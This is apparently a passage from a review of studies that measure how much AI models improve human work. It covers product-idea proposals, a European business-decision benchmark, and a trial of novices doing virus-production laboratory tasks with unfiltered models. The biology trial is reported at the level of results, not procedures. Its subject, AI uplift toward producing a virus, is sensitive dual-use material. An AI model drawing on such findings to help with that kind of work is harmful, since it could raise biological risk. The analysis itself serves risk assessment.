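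| | Product development is a core job | Product development is not a core job |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Individual with AI | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pair with AI | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Individuals for whom this was a core job gained slightly more from AI, by 0.11 standard deviations. The interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so either group could have gained more. AI helped the less experienced employees, while a human partner barely did, although the estimate for those pairs is very uncertain.

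AI broadened the ideas people proposed. Without it, R&D staff tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. This is evidence that a model can supply knowledge from a neighbouring field, though it concerns the kind of ideas people had rather than their quality. More technical ideas scored neither higher nor lower than others.

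The quality ratings may partly reflect length, as in Goh's treatment trial. Individuals without AI wrote about 380 words on average, and those with it wrote about 890. In many of the final proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. The experiment did not test GPT-4 without a person, which would have been especially informative because so much of the text came from it.

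One result suggests that people contributed some judgment in choosing ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because all of their ideas were better. They were also less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, so AI did not make people overconfident in this case.

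### European business decisions, where experts still lead

On GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, models now outscore specialists. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists outscore models on business decisions in Europe. The test, published in August, has 413 long questions on finance, marketing, general business and product management. The 47 experts who wrote the questions drew on cases from their own careers and included local details, such as when a German company has to consult its works council.

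For each question, the author also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should do. Other experts graded the answers without knowing who had written them. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality. The best of six models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. On a subset of 33 questions, experts solved 92.4%.

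The experts' lead is probably real, but three features of the test enlarge it:

- *Who wrote the answers.* The question's own author wrote the expert answer, after writing the checklist that graders used to mark it. Another expert in the same field would presumably have missed more of the items.
- *How the questions were chosen.* Authors rewrote each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller Anthropic model met no more than 60% of the checklist. They didn't apply any such filter to people.
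- *What the models could use.* They received one prompt and had no web search or files, which a manager using one at work would normally have.

The marks for general quality support this reading. Experts averaged 4.33 out of 5 for quality and Fable 5 averaged 4.14, while experts met 95% of the checklist items and Fable 5 met 62%. The two sets of averages cover different numbers of questions, but most of the gap seems to come from the checklist, where the authors had the greatest advantage. However, graders preferred the expert's answer to every model's in 74% of the rankings, which depend less directly on the checklist. All the researchers work for Sovrano AI, a company in the field.

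EuroExec had no assisted condition, so it doesn't show whether executives would do better with a model. The pattern in Vaccaro's 2024 review suggests that executives working with a model may do better than either alone, because the executives outperform the model. But experts who already solve 92.4% of the questions could gain at most 7.6 percentage points on that measure, so most of any benefit would have to be time saved or finer differences in quality.

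Checking a model's answers could use up much of the time saved. The graders needed about five hours for the six model answers to one question, or about 50 minutes per answer, though grading is slower than ordinary reading and some of the answers were very long. Even so, two graders often ranked the same answers quite differently. When experts disagree about which answer is best, it is hard to tell whether a person who changes a model's answer has corrected it.

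### From written answers to laboratory work

All the tasks so far produce a document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help people carry out a procedure. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

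Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence, which consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received only the goals and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block sensitive biology questions.

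Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Readers sometimes see only this comparison, which is a weak test because so few people in either group succeeded. If models raised the completion rate by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6% to 9.4%, a trial would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but it fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and a larger share of the model group reached every step but one.

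Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes no effect and some harm, but it makes a threefold improvement unlikely.

Novices gained about as many percentage points in growing cells as on written questions. Hong's novices gained 13.5 points in growing cells, from a baseline of 55%, while Zhang's gained 12 points on written questions, from about 5%, with models from the same period. Because the baselines were so far apart, Zhang's novices were about 3.4 times as accurate with a model, while the ratio for Hong's was 1.25. The two experiments also used different people and tasks. The laboratory results look much weaker for the complete sequence than for growing cells alone.

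Wrong information from the models is another explanation for the weak results, besides participants' lack of manual skill. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right sequences and materials. The models often gave wrong ones, and a novice couldn't easily notice the errors before the experiment went wrong. The group with models ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the correct ones.

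Text may not be the best kind of help for other parts of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had helped.

The trial also reports how many control participants used AI anyway, which studies rarely do. The researchers blocked models on the laptops and the network, and in the exit survey only 4 of 76 people admitted to occasional use. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

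The result applies to novices using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say earlier hands-on studies were rare and either very small or short. Participants' previous experience in biology did not clearly change the effect, but the researchers could test this only for the task of growing cells, and few participants had much experience.

An experienced biologist might get more from a model in the laboratory because they can already handle the equipment and would recognise a wrong reagent, or less because they already know the standard procedure. Experienced software developers were slower with AI in METR's first trial, but that result may not apply to laboratory work because programming needs no laboratory technique.

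### Which features predict whether a gain carries over

Comparing a new task with those already studied on a few features is a better way to predict a model's effect than knowing that the model helped doctors or law students. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

| Feature | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the person and the model alone | A stronger model brings more uplift, and a stronger person leaves more room for complementarity | Tested across many studies, but not by random assignment |
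| Ease of checking | People lose less to wrong answers when they can check them quickly | Conjectured |
| Need for physical skill | Gains are smaller in practice than on paper | Partly tested with novices, conjectured for experts |

Relative accuracy is the most useful of the three because anyone can measure it before running a trial. A law firm could have a few lawyers and a model answer the same 50 questions separately. If the model scores much higher, the firm should expect its lawyers to improve with the model's help but probably not to outscore the model alone. The questions have to reflect the firm's own work, because the consultants' experience shows that a model's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another.

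Ease of checking could plausibly explain several results. In the brand case, a consultant had to read the interviews closely to find the contradicting evidence, whereas a programmer can run the code. But the studies that differ in how easy answers are to check also differ in their participants, models and tasks. A direct test would give two groups of experts the same wrong answers, give only one group a quick way to check them, such as a link to the decisive passage, and compare o between the groups.

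Hong's trial measured how much a model improved participants' laboratory work, but not how much it improved their written work. A trial that asked each participant to write a plan and then carry it out, with half of them using a model throughout, would show how much of the improvement in the plan carries over to the laboratory. If it included trained biologists, it would also show whether the weak results come from inexperience or from wrong advice. Trained biologists would presumably make few mistakes of technique, so their failures with a model would more likely be due to the advice.
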